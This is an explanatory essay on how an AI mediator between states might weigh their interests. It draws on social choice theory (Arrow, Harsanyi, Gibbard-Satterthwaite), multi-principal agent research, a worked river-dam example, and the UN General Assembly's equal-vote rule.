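# How an AI mediating between states should weigh their interests

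## What does an AI have to decide when it mediates between states?

In international mediation, a third party helps states settle a dispute but cannot impose a result. The third party may be another government, an international organisation, a private foundation or a respected individual. It carries messages, drafts texts and proposes terms. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the paperwork, including reading submissions, grouping objections and writing the next draft. Any drafter, human or AI, has to decide how much weight to give each state's interests, even without instructions on the point. The drafter can treat every state alike, favour states with more people or larger economies, or focus on the people who would lose their land or water rather than on the governments' positions.

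### Mediators and adjudicators

A mediator is a third party that helps the sides reach an agreement they are free to refuse, whereas an adjudicator, such as the International Court of Justice or a tribunal of arbitrators that two states set up by treaty, makes a decision that binds them. Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, reserve the term "peace mediation" for facilitated dialogue and negotiation between the parties to a conflict, which leaves the decision with them.

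A state that dislikes a mediator's draft can walk away and take its disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. This option gives less protection to a state that failure would hurt badly. A country running out of water may sign a poor draft because having no agreement would be worse. A proposal can also shape the outcome without binding anyone. The World Bank had no authority over India and Pakistan when it mediated between them over the Indus. In 1954 it proposed giving the three eastern rivers to India and the three western ones to Pakistan, and the treaty they signed in 1960 divides the basin along those lines.

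In adjudication, AI assists arbitrators. *FutureDR.org*, a participant's account on Mediate.com, describes a June 2025 conference that the American Arbitration Association and its international arm held at the Peace Palace in The Hague. Two teams debated whether a tribunal should have to use AI for everything except an arbitrator's "core tasks". Even this motion, a bold one for lawyers, left the core tasks to people, and those presumably include the decision itself. A general news search found no state that has handed an AI a binding decision in a dispute with another state, though the search could have missed one.

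### What diplomats and mediators do with AI now

On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special representative for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, told journalists at a Moscow conference that AI helps in preparing for international negotiations. He described loading data into a neural network, asking it what an agreement, such as a diplomatic one, would look like, and then asking how to make the text reflect the Russian position more fully and argue it better, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). He added that people must always check the output and, according to Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026), that decisions should stay with a human.

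The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026), took Dmitriev to be talking about draft peace terms with Ukraine. His role in those talks makes that a natural guess, but he does not mention Ukraine in the words it quotes, and he did not name the model he uses. Whatever the drafts were, an AI used in this way advises one side. It gives weight to Russia's interest, and considers the other side's interest only because the other side has to sign.

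A trial in Bonn came closer to mediation. In July 2025 climate negotiators from nine African countries met at the UN climate convention's campus and used an AI tool from ComplexChaos, a Silicon Valley startup that ran the project with the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations. The tool wrote structured questions, pointed out perspectives the delegates had overlooked and combined their input into a running summary. *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, written by the startup's founders for the World Economic Forum, reports that 91% of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed, that empathy rose by 35% and that coordination time fell by 60%. These figures are poor evidence that the tool works, because they come from the vendor and rely on feedback after the sessions, and the article gives neither the number of delegates nor a comparison group.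 The trial does show that real delegates let software summarise what nine governments wanted. However, those governments were preparing a common position, which is much easier than settling a dispute.

Human mediators have used AI for longer, mostly to consult large numbers of people. According to Wählisch and Kufus, the office of the UN envoy for Yemen consulted hundreds of Yemeni civil society representatives in 2020 through a commercial tool called Remesh. The participants gave their views anonymously on a nationwide ceasefire, the political process and humanitarian needs, and their answers informed the UN's mediation strategy. The UN mission in Libya ran similar dialogues in 2020 and 2021, in which participants collectively called for an end to foreign intervention and for unified national institutions. CMI, a Finnish peace foundation, has since used Remesh with women's groups and young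 people in Sudan. In the South Caucasus it used another tool, Talk to the City, to sort responses by theme (CMI, 2026).

Sorting answers by theme also weights them, though it sounds clerical. If a program files a thousand answers under ten headings, its settings determine how many people must raise a point for it to get a heading, and the mediator who reads the summary may never learn about the points that too few people raised.

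Mediators want to keep AI in a supporting role. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. Participants found fragmented information and the number of actors in modern conflicts the most pressing problems, and they worried about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The report concludes that AI's most credible role is to strengthen work that a mediator controls, and it recommends starting with a narrow pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios. It also warns that AI could undermine a mediator's neutrality.

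No AI in these cases proposes terms to opposing governments, though researchers have tested AI mediators in experiments. Doing so would be a small change from present practice. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), which grew out of round tables with mediators, officials and technology companies, lists "generating options" among the functions AI could serve, by which it means identifying proposals to resolve the problems that arise in a conflict.

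### Why a mediator that cannot bind anyone still needs weights

If an AI writes forty draft agreements overnight and the negotiators have time to read only three, the AI or the person who configured it has to pick which three. Choosing the drafts most likely to succeed doesn't settle how to weigh the states' interests, because those drafts may be the ones that suit the strongest party.

Every draft disadvantages some states, which then object, and a redraft that satisfies one of them usually makes the terms worse for another. With a week left before the summit, the mediator can resolve perhaps two out of nine complaints.

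A mediating AI also has to decide what to call a fair compromise. If two states with 36 million and 1 million inhabitants split a river's water equally, each person in the small state gets 36 times as much as each person in the large one. An AI that calls either this division or an equal split per person "balanced" has taken a position, and the word will have some influence if both delegations believe the AI is impartial.

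An AI's weighting of interests still affects a mediation when a human stays in charge, which is the usual safeguard. If the AI shows a human mediator three of forty drafts, the mediator can choose freely only among those three. CMI's *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* sensibly commit the foundation to using AI strictly to support human decisions, never to determine them, and to treating its outputs as neither neutral nor complete. They also commit it to giving particular attention to women, young people, minorities and displaced populations, groups that may get very little attention from their own governments. Many mediators think this is right, but it is still a choice about whose interests count for more.

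A weight is the number that says how much one party's interest counts in a collective decision. A social welfare function is a rule that turns the interests of many parties into one ranking of outcomes. In its simplest form one scores each outcome for every party, multiplies each score by that party's weight, and adds up:

W = w1·U1 + … + wn·Un

Here n is the number of parties, U1 is how good the outcome is for the first party, w1 is that party's weight, and so on to the nth. The outcome with the highest W ranks first. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them doesn't change the ranking. But doubling one party's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight, so choosing how to measure a party's gains partly decides the weighting. The sum also relies on interpersonal comparison, which means judging that one party gains more from an outcome than another loses.

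Nobody has to type these numbers in for them to be at work. Imagine that draft X gives the first state 1 unit of benefit and the second state nothing, while draft Y gives the first nothing and the second 3 units. X has the higher W only if w1 is more than three times w2. An AI that regularly puts drafts like X on top is behaving as if the first state's interest counted more than three times as much as the second's, whatever its developers intended. (This assumes that its choices fit a weighted sum at all. They may not, and an AI with no consistent ranking is hardly a better mediator.)

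Dialogue Action's report in effect objects to this whole way of thinking. It argues that parties to an armed conflict seldom run a simple cost-benefit analysis. Conflict is emotional, relationships between the negotiators can matter more than the content of the text, and the answer may not lie in finding an optimal solution by machine. This is surely right as a description of peace talks, and it should make anyone cautious about filling in the U's, because humiliation and fear are hard to measure. The objection applies less to the w's, because a mediator who cares only about relationships still decides whom to invite, whose grievance to hear first and whose version goes into the text.

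There are four common ways to weight the interests at stake. The first gives every state equal weight, following sovereign equality, the legal principle that all states have the same standing whatever their size or wealth. The UN General Assembly votes this way. The second weights states by population, and the third by economic size, which largely determines votes at the International Monetary Fund. The fourth counts the individuals a decision affects instead of their governments, and weights each person by how much they stand to gain or lose.

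### Five states on one river

An invented case shows how far these can pull apart. Five states share a river. A has 36 million people, B has 16 million, C has 9 million, D has 4 million and E has 1 million. An AI mediator has three drafts in hand:

- The high dam would bring everyone in A and C a gain of 1 unit of well-being. Its reservoir would flood the land of 2 million people in B, who would lose 30 units each, and everyone in D and E would lose 0.1. The other 14 million people in B would notice no difference.
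- The low dam would give everyone in B, C and D a gain of 1, and everyone in A and E would lose 0.5.
- The withdrawal cap, a limit on how much water each state may take, would give everyone in C, D and E a gain of 1, and everyone in A and B would lose 0.5.

Each government backs a draft if its own people benefit on balance. The mediator puts a draft forward only if it has more than half the votes, and the states can still refuse it afterwards. The mediator still has to decide how many votes each state has. The table includes equal votes, votes in proportion to population, and votes in proportion to the square root of population (6, 4, 3, 2 and 1). The square-root rule is a compromise between the other two, and the argument for it is based on how likely one citizen's vote is to change the result. Under the rule in the last row, governments have no votes, and a draft passes if the gains and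 losses of all 66 million people add up to a positive total.

| Rule | High dam | Low dam | Withdrawal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | fails, 2 of 5 | passes, 3 of 5 | passes, 3 of 5 |
| Votes by population | passes, 45 of 66 | fails, 29 of 66 | fails, 14 of 66 |
| Votes by square root of population | passes, 9 of 16 | passes, 9 of 16 | fails, 6 of 16 |
| Sum of individual gains and losses | fails, −15.5 million | passes, +10.5 million | fails, −12 million |

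The four rules give four different sets of decisions from the same facts and governments. Each draft passes under at least one rule and fails under at least one other.

All four rows are versions of the formula for W. For the voting rules, U is +1 when a government is in favour and −1 when it is against, and a draft passes when W is above zero. With population weights, W for the high dam is 36 − 16 + 9 − 4 − 1 = 24. In the last row, every weight is 1 and U is the total gain or loss of a state's people, so W for the same dam is 36 − 60 + 9 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −15.5. Both calculations take population into account, but they give opposite results for both dams because a vote records only whether a state is for or against a draft, not how much its people would gain or lose. B's "no" to the high dam counts for 16 votes whether its people would lose their homes or a little fishing.

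The rules also differ on which state's objection the mediator should address. A and E both oppose the low dam, which would cause each of their inhabitants to lose half a unit. Compensating E would take 0.5 million units of benefit, while compensating A would take 18 million. If states count equally, the mediator should clearly start with E, whose support would raise the draft from 3 votes to 4 for very little compensation. If population counts, E's support would bring the total to only 30 of 66, which is too few, so the mediator should focus on A.

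The table has no row for votes weighted by economic output because the result depends on which states are rich. If A produced more than half of the basin's output, it would decide every question alone, and the decisions would match those under population votes. If B produced more than half, the high dam and the cap would fail and the low dam would pass. These results match the last row of the table only because the people who would lose their land happen to live in the rich state.

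In the example, each government also votes for what benefits its people, which real governments may not always do. Suppose instead that A paid B's officials to consent to the high dam. The dam would then pass with 3 of 5 votes if each state's vote counted equally, 61 of 66 if votes were weighted by population, and 13 of 16 if they were weighted by the square root of population. The 2 million people in the valley would still lose their land.

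## Is there a neutral way to combine national preferences?

In the river example, each government voted yes or no on one draft at a time, but a mediator usually has to compare several drafts. A neutral method would combine the states' rankings into a joint ranking that nobody could call biased, so the mediator would not have to choose weights. Several theorems in social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, concern the limits of such methods.

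### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose that states A, B and C can afford only one joint project, and rank the three candidates like this:

| State | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | power plant | canal | flood barrier |
| B | canal | flood barrier | power plant |
| C | flood barrier | power plant | canal |

The mediator compares the projects in pairs, with one vote per state. The plant beats the canal, because A and C prefer it. The canal beats the barrier, because A and B prefer it. But the barrier beats the plant, because B and C prefer it, so the votes don't produce a consistent ranking. Whichever project the mediator proposes, two of the three states would rather have a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

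The mediator could hold only two votes, but then their order decides the result. If it puts the plant against the canal and then the winner against the barrier, the barrier wins. If it starts with the canal and the barrier, the plant wins, and if it starts with the barrier and the plant, the canal wins. An AI that sorts drafts by comparing two at a time can pick a winner this way without anyone noticing.

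Giving larger states more votes doesn't solve the problem. Under the square-root rule, A, B and C have 6, 4 and 3 votes, so any two still outvote the third and the circle remains. Votes by population (36, 16 and 9) break the circle, but only because A then has more than half the votes, so its ranking becomes the group's.

If three states each rank three options without ties, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, run in a circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, this share grows with the number of voters and options if all combinations are equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make circles much rarer. States' preferences are far from random, since allies and neighbours often want similar things, so a mediator would probably meet a circle only occasionally.

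### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He listed conditions that a reasonable method should meet and proved that no method meets them all. His theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out in its modern form, applies whenever a finite group of two or more parties ranks more than two options. No rule for turning their rankings into a collective one satisfies all five of these conditions:

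- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the parties could have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if every party strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no party whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
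- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how each party ranks those two.

A mediator that sees only rankings therefore has to give up at least one of them. Comparing drafts by majority vote violates social ordering, as the three projects show. Most familiar voting methods violate independence instead. The Borda count, for example, awards points for each draft's place in each ranking, so two drafts can swap places because one state has changed its mind about a third draft. This fault is tolerable in a club election, but in a mediation it gives whoever chooses the list of drafts some influence over which one wins.

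Another possibility is to loosen the social ordering condition, so that strict preferences still have to be consistent but ties don't. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that this leaves only oligarchies, in which a fixed group gets its way when its members agree and each member can block what it opposes. If every state belongs to the group, the result resembles what diplomats call consensus. This rule treats all states alike, but it counts two drafts as tied whenever states disagree about them, so it can't rank the drafts that a mediator needs to rank.

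The theorem doesn't apply to some negotiations because the states' preferences follow a pattern. Suppose five states have to agree how much water a dam should release. Their ideal amounts are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units, and each state likes an amount less the further it is from that state's ideal. The middle amount, 30, then beats any other in a majority vote. Against 40, it has the support of the states that want 10, 20 and 30. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that circles of majority preferences can't arise among an odd number of voters with preferences of this kind, which economists call single-peaked. Negotiations over one number, such as a deadline or a payment, may well fit the pattern. A peace agreement that covers borders, prisoners and money does not, because its possible versions can't all be ordered along a single line. The mediator could take the issues one at a time, though the states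 would then find it harder to trade a concession on one for a gain on another.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply if the states grade the drafts instead of ranking them. A mediator could ask each state to grade each draft as good, acceptable or unacceptable, and then order the drafts by their median grade. With an odd number of states, this satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. But the grades must mean the same thing to every state, and they may not, because diplomats are known for using "unacceptable" freely. If each state can have its own standard for the word, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

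### Comparing gains between countries

Rankings leave out how strongly each party feels, but the economist Amartya Sen proved that adding this information doesn't by itself remove Arrow's impossibility. Even if the mediator knows that the plant is worth twice as much to A as the canal, and has similar figures for B and C, the impossibility remains as long as the mediator can't compare A's figures with B's. The usual solution is therefore to allow interpersonal comparison, and the rules a mediator can use depend on the kind of comparison it is prepared to make.

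If a mediator can compare levels of welfare, for example by saying that D would be worse off under the low dam than E under the withdrawal cap, it can rank drafts by how well the worst-off party does. This rule, called maximin, resembles John Rawls's principle of justice. To add up gains and losses, the mediator must compare their sizes, for example by saying that B's loss is twice A's gain. A mediator that can do neither may still know whether each party is above or below some fixed line, and can favour the draft that leaves the fewest parties below it. The disagreement point is an obvious choice of line, because a state below it has no reason to sign.

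All of these comparisons are harder between countries than between people. A country has no feelings, so the mediator first has to decide whether its "gain" means the satisfaction of its government or the well-being of its inhabitants. It then needs a common scale, and a simple one gives each state 0 for its least preferred draft and 1 for its favourite. On this scale, a state that might lose its only port counts as having no more at stake than one that might lose a customs post. The scale also rewards extravagance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people when it questions whether it is fair to treat a modest person with cheap food as equal in welfare to someone whom only caviar satisfies.

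Measuring gains in things outsiders can check, such as water per person, income or years of life, is easier to defend, although the choice of measure affects who wins. A flood usually destroys more dollars' worth of property in a rich country than in a poor one, even if it ruins the same number of lives, so some climate economists count a dollar lost in a poor country for more than a dollar lost in a rich one. The Nash solution, from bargaining theory, avoids comparing the parties' scales by choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement.

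### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose the mediator has a set of utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each party. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to show how to combine them.

His argument relies on choices under risk. A party that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Its choices between gambles reveal its utilities. If A is indifferent between getting the canal for certain and a coin toss between the plant and the barrier, then the canal's utility is halfway between the other two, and A's utilities could be 10 for the plant, 5 for the canal and 0 for the barrier.

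The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the exact premises in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each party ranks risky prospects by expected utility, and so does whoever makes the overall ranking, here the mediator. The mediator also respects unanimity. If every party finds one prospect at least as good as another, the mediator does too, and if at least one of them also finds it strictly better, so does the mediator. It follows that the mediator ranks prospects by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, the formula for W given earlier.

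The proof assumes that the mediator is indifferent between two prospects whenever all the parties are, so the mediator's score for a prospect can depend only on the parties' scores. For the mediator and every party, a coin toss between two outcomes scores halfway between them. The mediator's score must therefore rise in a straight line with each party's score, which only a weighted sum does.

A mediator that rejects weighted sums has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. For example, suppose a safe deal gives two states 4 units each, while a coin toss gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Each state expects 5 units from the coin toss and prefers it. A mediator that judges every final outcome by its worst-off party chooses the safe deal, because the coin toss always leaves one state with nothing. This overrides a preference that both states share. Many people would side with the mediator,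 and some philosophers reject Harsanyi's unanimity premise for this sort of reason. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding up well-being, which earlier utilitarians had taken for granted.

The theorem does not determine the weights, since any positive weights satisfy its premises, including a million for A and one for B. The mediator also cannot infer the right weights from states' choices, because multiplying all of A's utilities by ten would not change A's choices. Greaves accepts this limit and treats the theorem as supporting weighted utilitarianism at most.

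In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer chooses as if they had an equal chance of being any member of society. In the river case, the weights depend on whether states or people count as the members. If the observer might be any of the five states, each state gets a fifth of the total weight. If the observer might be any of the 66 million inhabitants, A gets more than half and E gets less than 2%.

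A different objection, raised by Sen and developed by the economist John Weymark, concerns what the utilities measure. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) traces it to the claim that expected utility theory only ranks options, whereas a utilitarian sum needs meaningful amounts. Suppose A's real well-being is 0 with the barrier, 25 with the canal and 100 with the plant. A very cautious state could still be indifferent between the canal and the coin toss, so its utilities would be 0, 5 and 10 as before. A mediator that adds up utilities then counts the steps from barrier to canal and from canal to plant as equal, although the second adds three times as much well-being. Sen and Weymark would therefore say that the mediator isn't adding up well-being.

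Greaves replies that this assumes a precise scale of well-being that exists apart from choices under risk, and that there may be no such scale. On her account, what the early utilitarians meant by happiness or well-being was too imprecise to settle whether the canal was worth a quarter of the plant or half of it. Harsanyi offered one way to make the meaning precise, so the dispute is about meaning and he made no substantive mistake. This is a reasonable defence of Harsanyi, but it helps a mediator less. Two states with the same land and lives at stake can have different utilities because one government is more averse to risk, and the mediator still has to decide whether that aversion should affect the result.

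### When states disagree about the future

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone gives the same probabilities to the same events, but states often disagree about things like how fast a glacier will melt, what oil will cost and who would win a war. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) examines how such disagreement affects the weights when an agent, such as an AI system, acts for two or more principals, who may be people, companies or states.

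In their example, a robot will give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob or cut it in half for them to share. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy. A robot that gives fixed weights to their interests can't follow that policy. With equal weights it always cuts the cake, since 20 + 20 is more than 30, and if one weight is more than twice the other it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

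Fixed weights are thus generally not Pareto-optimal when beliefs differ, which means that some other policy would be better for one party, by its own lights, without being worse for another. Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent has to maximise

w1·P1·U1 + w2·P2·U2

where w1 is the weight that the first party started with, P1 is the probability it had given to what the agent has since observed, and U1 is the utility it now expects, judged by its own beliefs. The probabilities come in because the parties choose the policy in advance. Alice then values a slice of red cake at 0.9 times its utility and Bob values it at 0.1 times, and the best policy has to take both discounts into account. If the parties share the same beliefs, P1 equals P2, the weights stay in their original ratio and Harsanyi's formula returns.

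Suppose that states A and B appoint an AI to manage a joint fund and give it equal weights of 0.5. A thinks there is an 80% chance of a drought next year, and B thinks there is a 20% chance. If the drought comes, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. If it doesn't come, the ratio is 4 to 1 in B's favour. These shifts compound, so if both states made the same forecasts every year and the drought lasted five years, the ratio would reach 1,024 to 1 in A's favour. A state that gave a 0% chance to something that then happened would permanently lose all its weight.

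Critch and Russell note that agreements giving more weight to the party whose predictions prove right help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) illustrates how a party can lose out, using a simulated agent on a frozen lake with two goals, one for each principal. Principal 1 believed that the agent's moves always succeeded, while Principal 2 believed that one in five failed. The agent set off towards Principal 2's goal. After eight successful moves in a row, which multiplied Principal 1's relative weight by about six, it turned towards Principal 1's goal, and the reward that Principal 2 could still expect fell sharply. In a run where moves could fail, the first one did, and Principal 1's weight dropped to zero at once. Desai and colleagues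 warn that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation.

The principals in this toy experiment couldn't leave, but states can, and the ministers who trusted the 20% forecast may be out of office when the drought arrives. A state whose weight has fallen to a fifth of the total will probably stay only if leaving would be worse for it. The states could set a minimum weight in advance or pay deposits that a state would forfeit by leaving, although a minimum weight gives up part of the gain that made the bet attractive. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) provides a general method for analyzing contracts that a party can abandon. In standard models of such contracts, when a party would otherwise leave, its weight rises just enough to keep it in. This rule preserves the agreement, but it favors the state with the best disagreement point, however poor its forecasts were.

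Unlike Critch and Russell's agent, a mediator can't carry out a policy, but it can write the same bets into a treaty as clauses that take effect if the rains fail or the price of gas doubles. It has to decide whether it should. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. The French decision theorist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. A mediator that respected every shared preference would have to recommend the war.

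One possible test is to respect a shared preference only if a single set of probabilities could justify it for everyone. A bet on the drought fails this test if A and B value the fund as Alice and Bob value the cake. A would then prefer the bet to an equal split only if the chance of drought were above two thirds, and B only if it were below one third. The test seems right for wars, where a mistaken belief gets people killed. It is less clear that a mediator should stop two governments from making a bet about rainfall that both understand and can afford to lose.

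### States that know the rule

The mediator also has to rely on what states report about their own preferences. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost any rule sometimes gives a party a reason to lie. Their theorem covers rules that accept every combination of rankings, always choose exactly one winner and give at least three options a chance of winning. Unless such a rule has a dictator, a party can sometimes get a result it prefers by reporting a false ranking.

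Under the Borda count, a state can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose states A, B and C rank four drafts, giving 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, 2 to their third and 1 to their fourth. A's true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, while B and C both have the order 2, 1, 3, 4. Draft 2 wins by 11 points to draft 1's 10. If A moves draft 2 to last place, draft 2 falls to 9 points and draft 1, A's favourite, wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same rankings and notes that this works only if the other voters don't do the same. If B and C also misreport, by putting draft 1 last, drafts 2 and 3 tie for first place with 9 points each. Draft 3 then has an even chance of becoming the mediator's proposal, although all three states prefer both draft 1 and draft 2 to it.

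In ordinary elections this may not matter much, because voters seldom know how everyone else will vote or have the means to work out the best lie. For some voting rules, finding that lie is computationally hard. Neither obstacle is likely to stop a government. Its diplomats' job is to find out what other governments want, and five drafts can be ranked in only 120 ways. If the mediator is an AI that anyone can use, a delegation can test every ranking on its own copy and submit whichever works best. Keeping the rule secret would make this harder, but few states would trust a mediator that refused to explain how it ranked their proposals.

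Asking states for numbers instead of rankings makes lying easier, since a state that wants more influence over a weighted sum can double its figures. Critch and Russell's result doesn't deal with lies about beliefs, because they assume each party knows what the other really believes.

A mediator has some protection against misreported preferences in simple cases. In a majority vote between two drafts, a state can't do better than to vote for the one it prefers, though someone first has to choose the two drafts. The middle-amount rule for the dam doesn't reward exaggeration either. If the state that wants 40 units asks for 100, the middle stays at 30, and if it asks for 5, the middle moves to 20, further from what it wants. In more complicated negotiations, the mediator can rely less on what governments report and more on what it can check. A government can exaggerate how much it would mind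 losing a valley, but the mediator can count the houses there from satellite images.

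## Should every state count equally, as in the UN General Assembly?

No method of combining preferences determines how much weight a mediator should give each state, but 193 governments have already accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly. An AI that gave states equal weight could therefore cite the UN Charter, a treaty that all of its users had joined.

### One vote each, and five vetoes

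Article 2(1) of the 1945 United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Article 18 applies this principle by giving each member one vote in the General Assembly. Important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget, need two thirds of the members present and voting. Other questions need a simple majority. A member two full years behind with its dues can lose its vote.

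Most of these votes produce only recommendations. The Assembly can set what members owe to the UN budget, but it can't order a state to stop a war. That power belongs to the Security Council, whose decisions all members have agreed to carry out. Each of the Council's 15 members has one vote, but Article 27 lets China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each veto any decision that isn't procedural. On 18 September 2025, according to the campaign group Citizens for Global Solutions, 14 members voted for a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza and the release of all hostages, but the United States vetoed it. Article 27 makes an exception that matters for mediation, which is that a state must abstain when the Council recommends how to peacefully settle a dispute to which that state is a party.

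Grenville Clark, an American who took part in the debates that led to the UN's creation, offered one explanation for why the drafters put both rules into one treaty. He argued that the great powers could accept equal votes in the Assembly because they meant it to be mainly advisory, and they kept the real power in the Council, where each of them could block what it disliked. *The General Assembly*, a chapter on UN reform published by Cambridge University Press, endorses his view and adds that the great powers may have weakened the Assembly on purpose. Clark wanted a much stronger Assembly, so he had a reason to read the bargain this way, but the early record fits his account. In the UN's first years the United States and its allies had a working majority in the Assembly, and the Soviet Union relied on its veto, casting 108 of the 119 vetoes between 1946 and 1970. The United States cast its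 first veto in 1970, after decolonisation had ended that majority.

### The case for equality

One argument for equal votes is that international law mostly binds a state only to what it has accepted. A treaty that Tuvalu hasn't joined puts no duties on Tuvalu, however many people live in the countries that have joined. No state can consent for another, so India and Tuvalu are equal in this respect. This is a good argument for an equal right to refuse, but a vote is a way to bind states that said no. A state that loses a vote hasn't consented to the result, whether votes are equal or weighted by population. States can also consent to unequal rules, as they did when they joined the UN and accepted the veto. In a mediation, every state can refuse the draft, so states already have the equal right that this argument supports.

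Small states also value the vote as protection. According to Worldometer's 2026 figures, which draw on UN projections, seven countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) have 51% of the world's people. If votes were proportional to population and a simple majority were enough, those seven governments could outvote the other 186. An equal vote also gives large states a reason to listen to small ones, because they want small states' votes.

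Equal voting also gives large states a reason to buy small states' votes. In *Revitalizing the United Nations*, Schwartzberg (2004), a political geographer who spent decades on plans for UN reform, argues that major powers use bribes and threats to win the votes of weak states, and that they would do so less if those votes counted for less. He concedes that it is hard to establish how far such pressure has changed important results. Still, his point shows a limit to the protection that equal voting gives small states. A neighbour that controls a small state's only railway has power over it that no voting rule removes, and can use that power to get its vote as well.

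A third defence is based on the "equal rights and self-determination of peoples" in Article 1 of the Charter. If every people has the same right to govern itself, perhaps their governments should meet as equals. But states don't correspond neatly to peoples. Czechoslovakia had one vote until it split in 1993 into two countries with one vote each. East and West Germany went from two votes to one when they united in 1990, as did North and South Yemen. Ukraine and Belarus had their own seats from 1945, although both were then part of the Soviet Union, while the Kurds, who number tens of millions, have never had one. Self-determination gives a people a strong claim to decide its own affairs, such as who governs it and what language its children learn in, but it is much less clear that it gives every people the same say over a shared river or a global tax on shipping.

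The last argument is that nobody agrees on how to measure a state's size. The table uses figures from *The General Assembly* to show three measures for a few members, all as percentages of the UN total. The population shares are for 2017 and the budget shares for 2019 to 2021. The last column averages the three measures, and Schwartzberg proposed using this average as each state's share of the votes.

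| Member | Population | Budget contributions | Equal share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.52 | 12.01 | 0.52 | 10.35 |
| United States | 4.35 | 22.00 | 0.52 | 8.96 |
| India | 17.89 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 6.41 |
| Japan | 1.69 | 8.56 | 0.52 | 3.59 |
| Nigeria | 2.55 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.11 |
| Lesotho | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

India had more than ten times Japan's population but made less than a tenth of Japan's contributions. Even a single measure can vary widely with the method used. The average Indian income in 2017 was $1,976 at market exchange rates, but about $7,194 after adjusting for India's lower prices. With so much room for dispute, giving each state one vote has the advantage of being easy to check and not depending on statistics that could be manipulated.

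However, giving every state the same weight is also a way of measuring them, and it conflicts with every other measure. Governments can disagree about whether India or Japan is bigger, but no one doubts that both are bigger than Lesotho, and equal weighting counts all three the same.

### From India to Tuvalu

India and Tuvalu have equal votes in the General Assembly, although India has about 1.477 billion people in 2026 and Tuvalu has 9,362, a ratio of roughly 157,700 to 1.

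A decision on an important question needs two thirds of the members present and voting, which is 129 if all 193 vote. The 129 smallest, from Somalia down to Tuvalu, have about 727 million people between them, which is 8.8% of the world's population, or about half of India's. Together they could pass a decision even if every other member voted against it. Blocking one takes 65 members, and the 65 smallest have about 78 million people, fewer than Germany. If many members abstain, an even smaller share could be enough.

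Schwartzberg calls the situation absurd, but he accepts that small states seldom if ever vote as a bloc, because countries like Liechtenstein and Kiribati have very little in common. Assembly majorities have followed alliances more than size. The developing countries that have dominated the Assembly since the 1960s include India and often vote with China, so their majorities usually represent most of the world's people as well as most of its states. It is therefore rare for states with a small share of the world's people to outvote the rest. But an AI that gives every state equal weight would apply the rule to whichever states were in the talks, and if those were one very populous state and four microstates, this would happen routinely.

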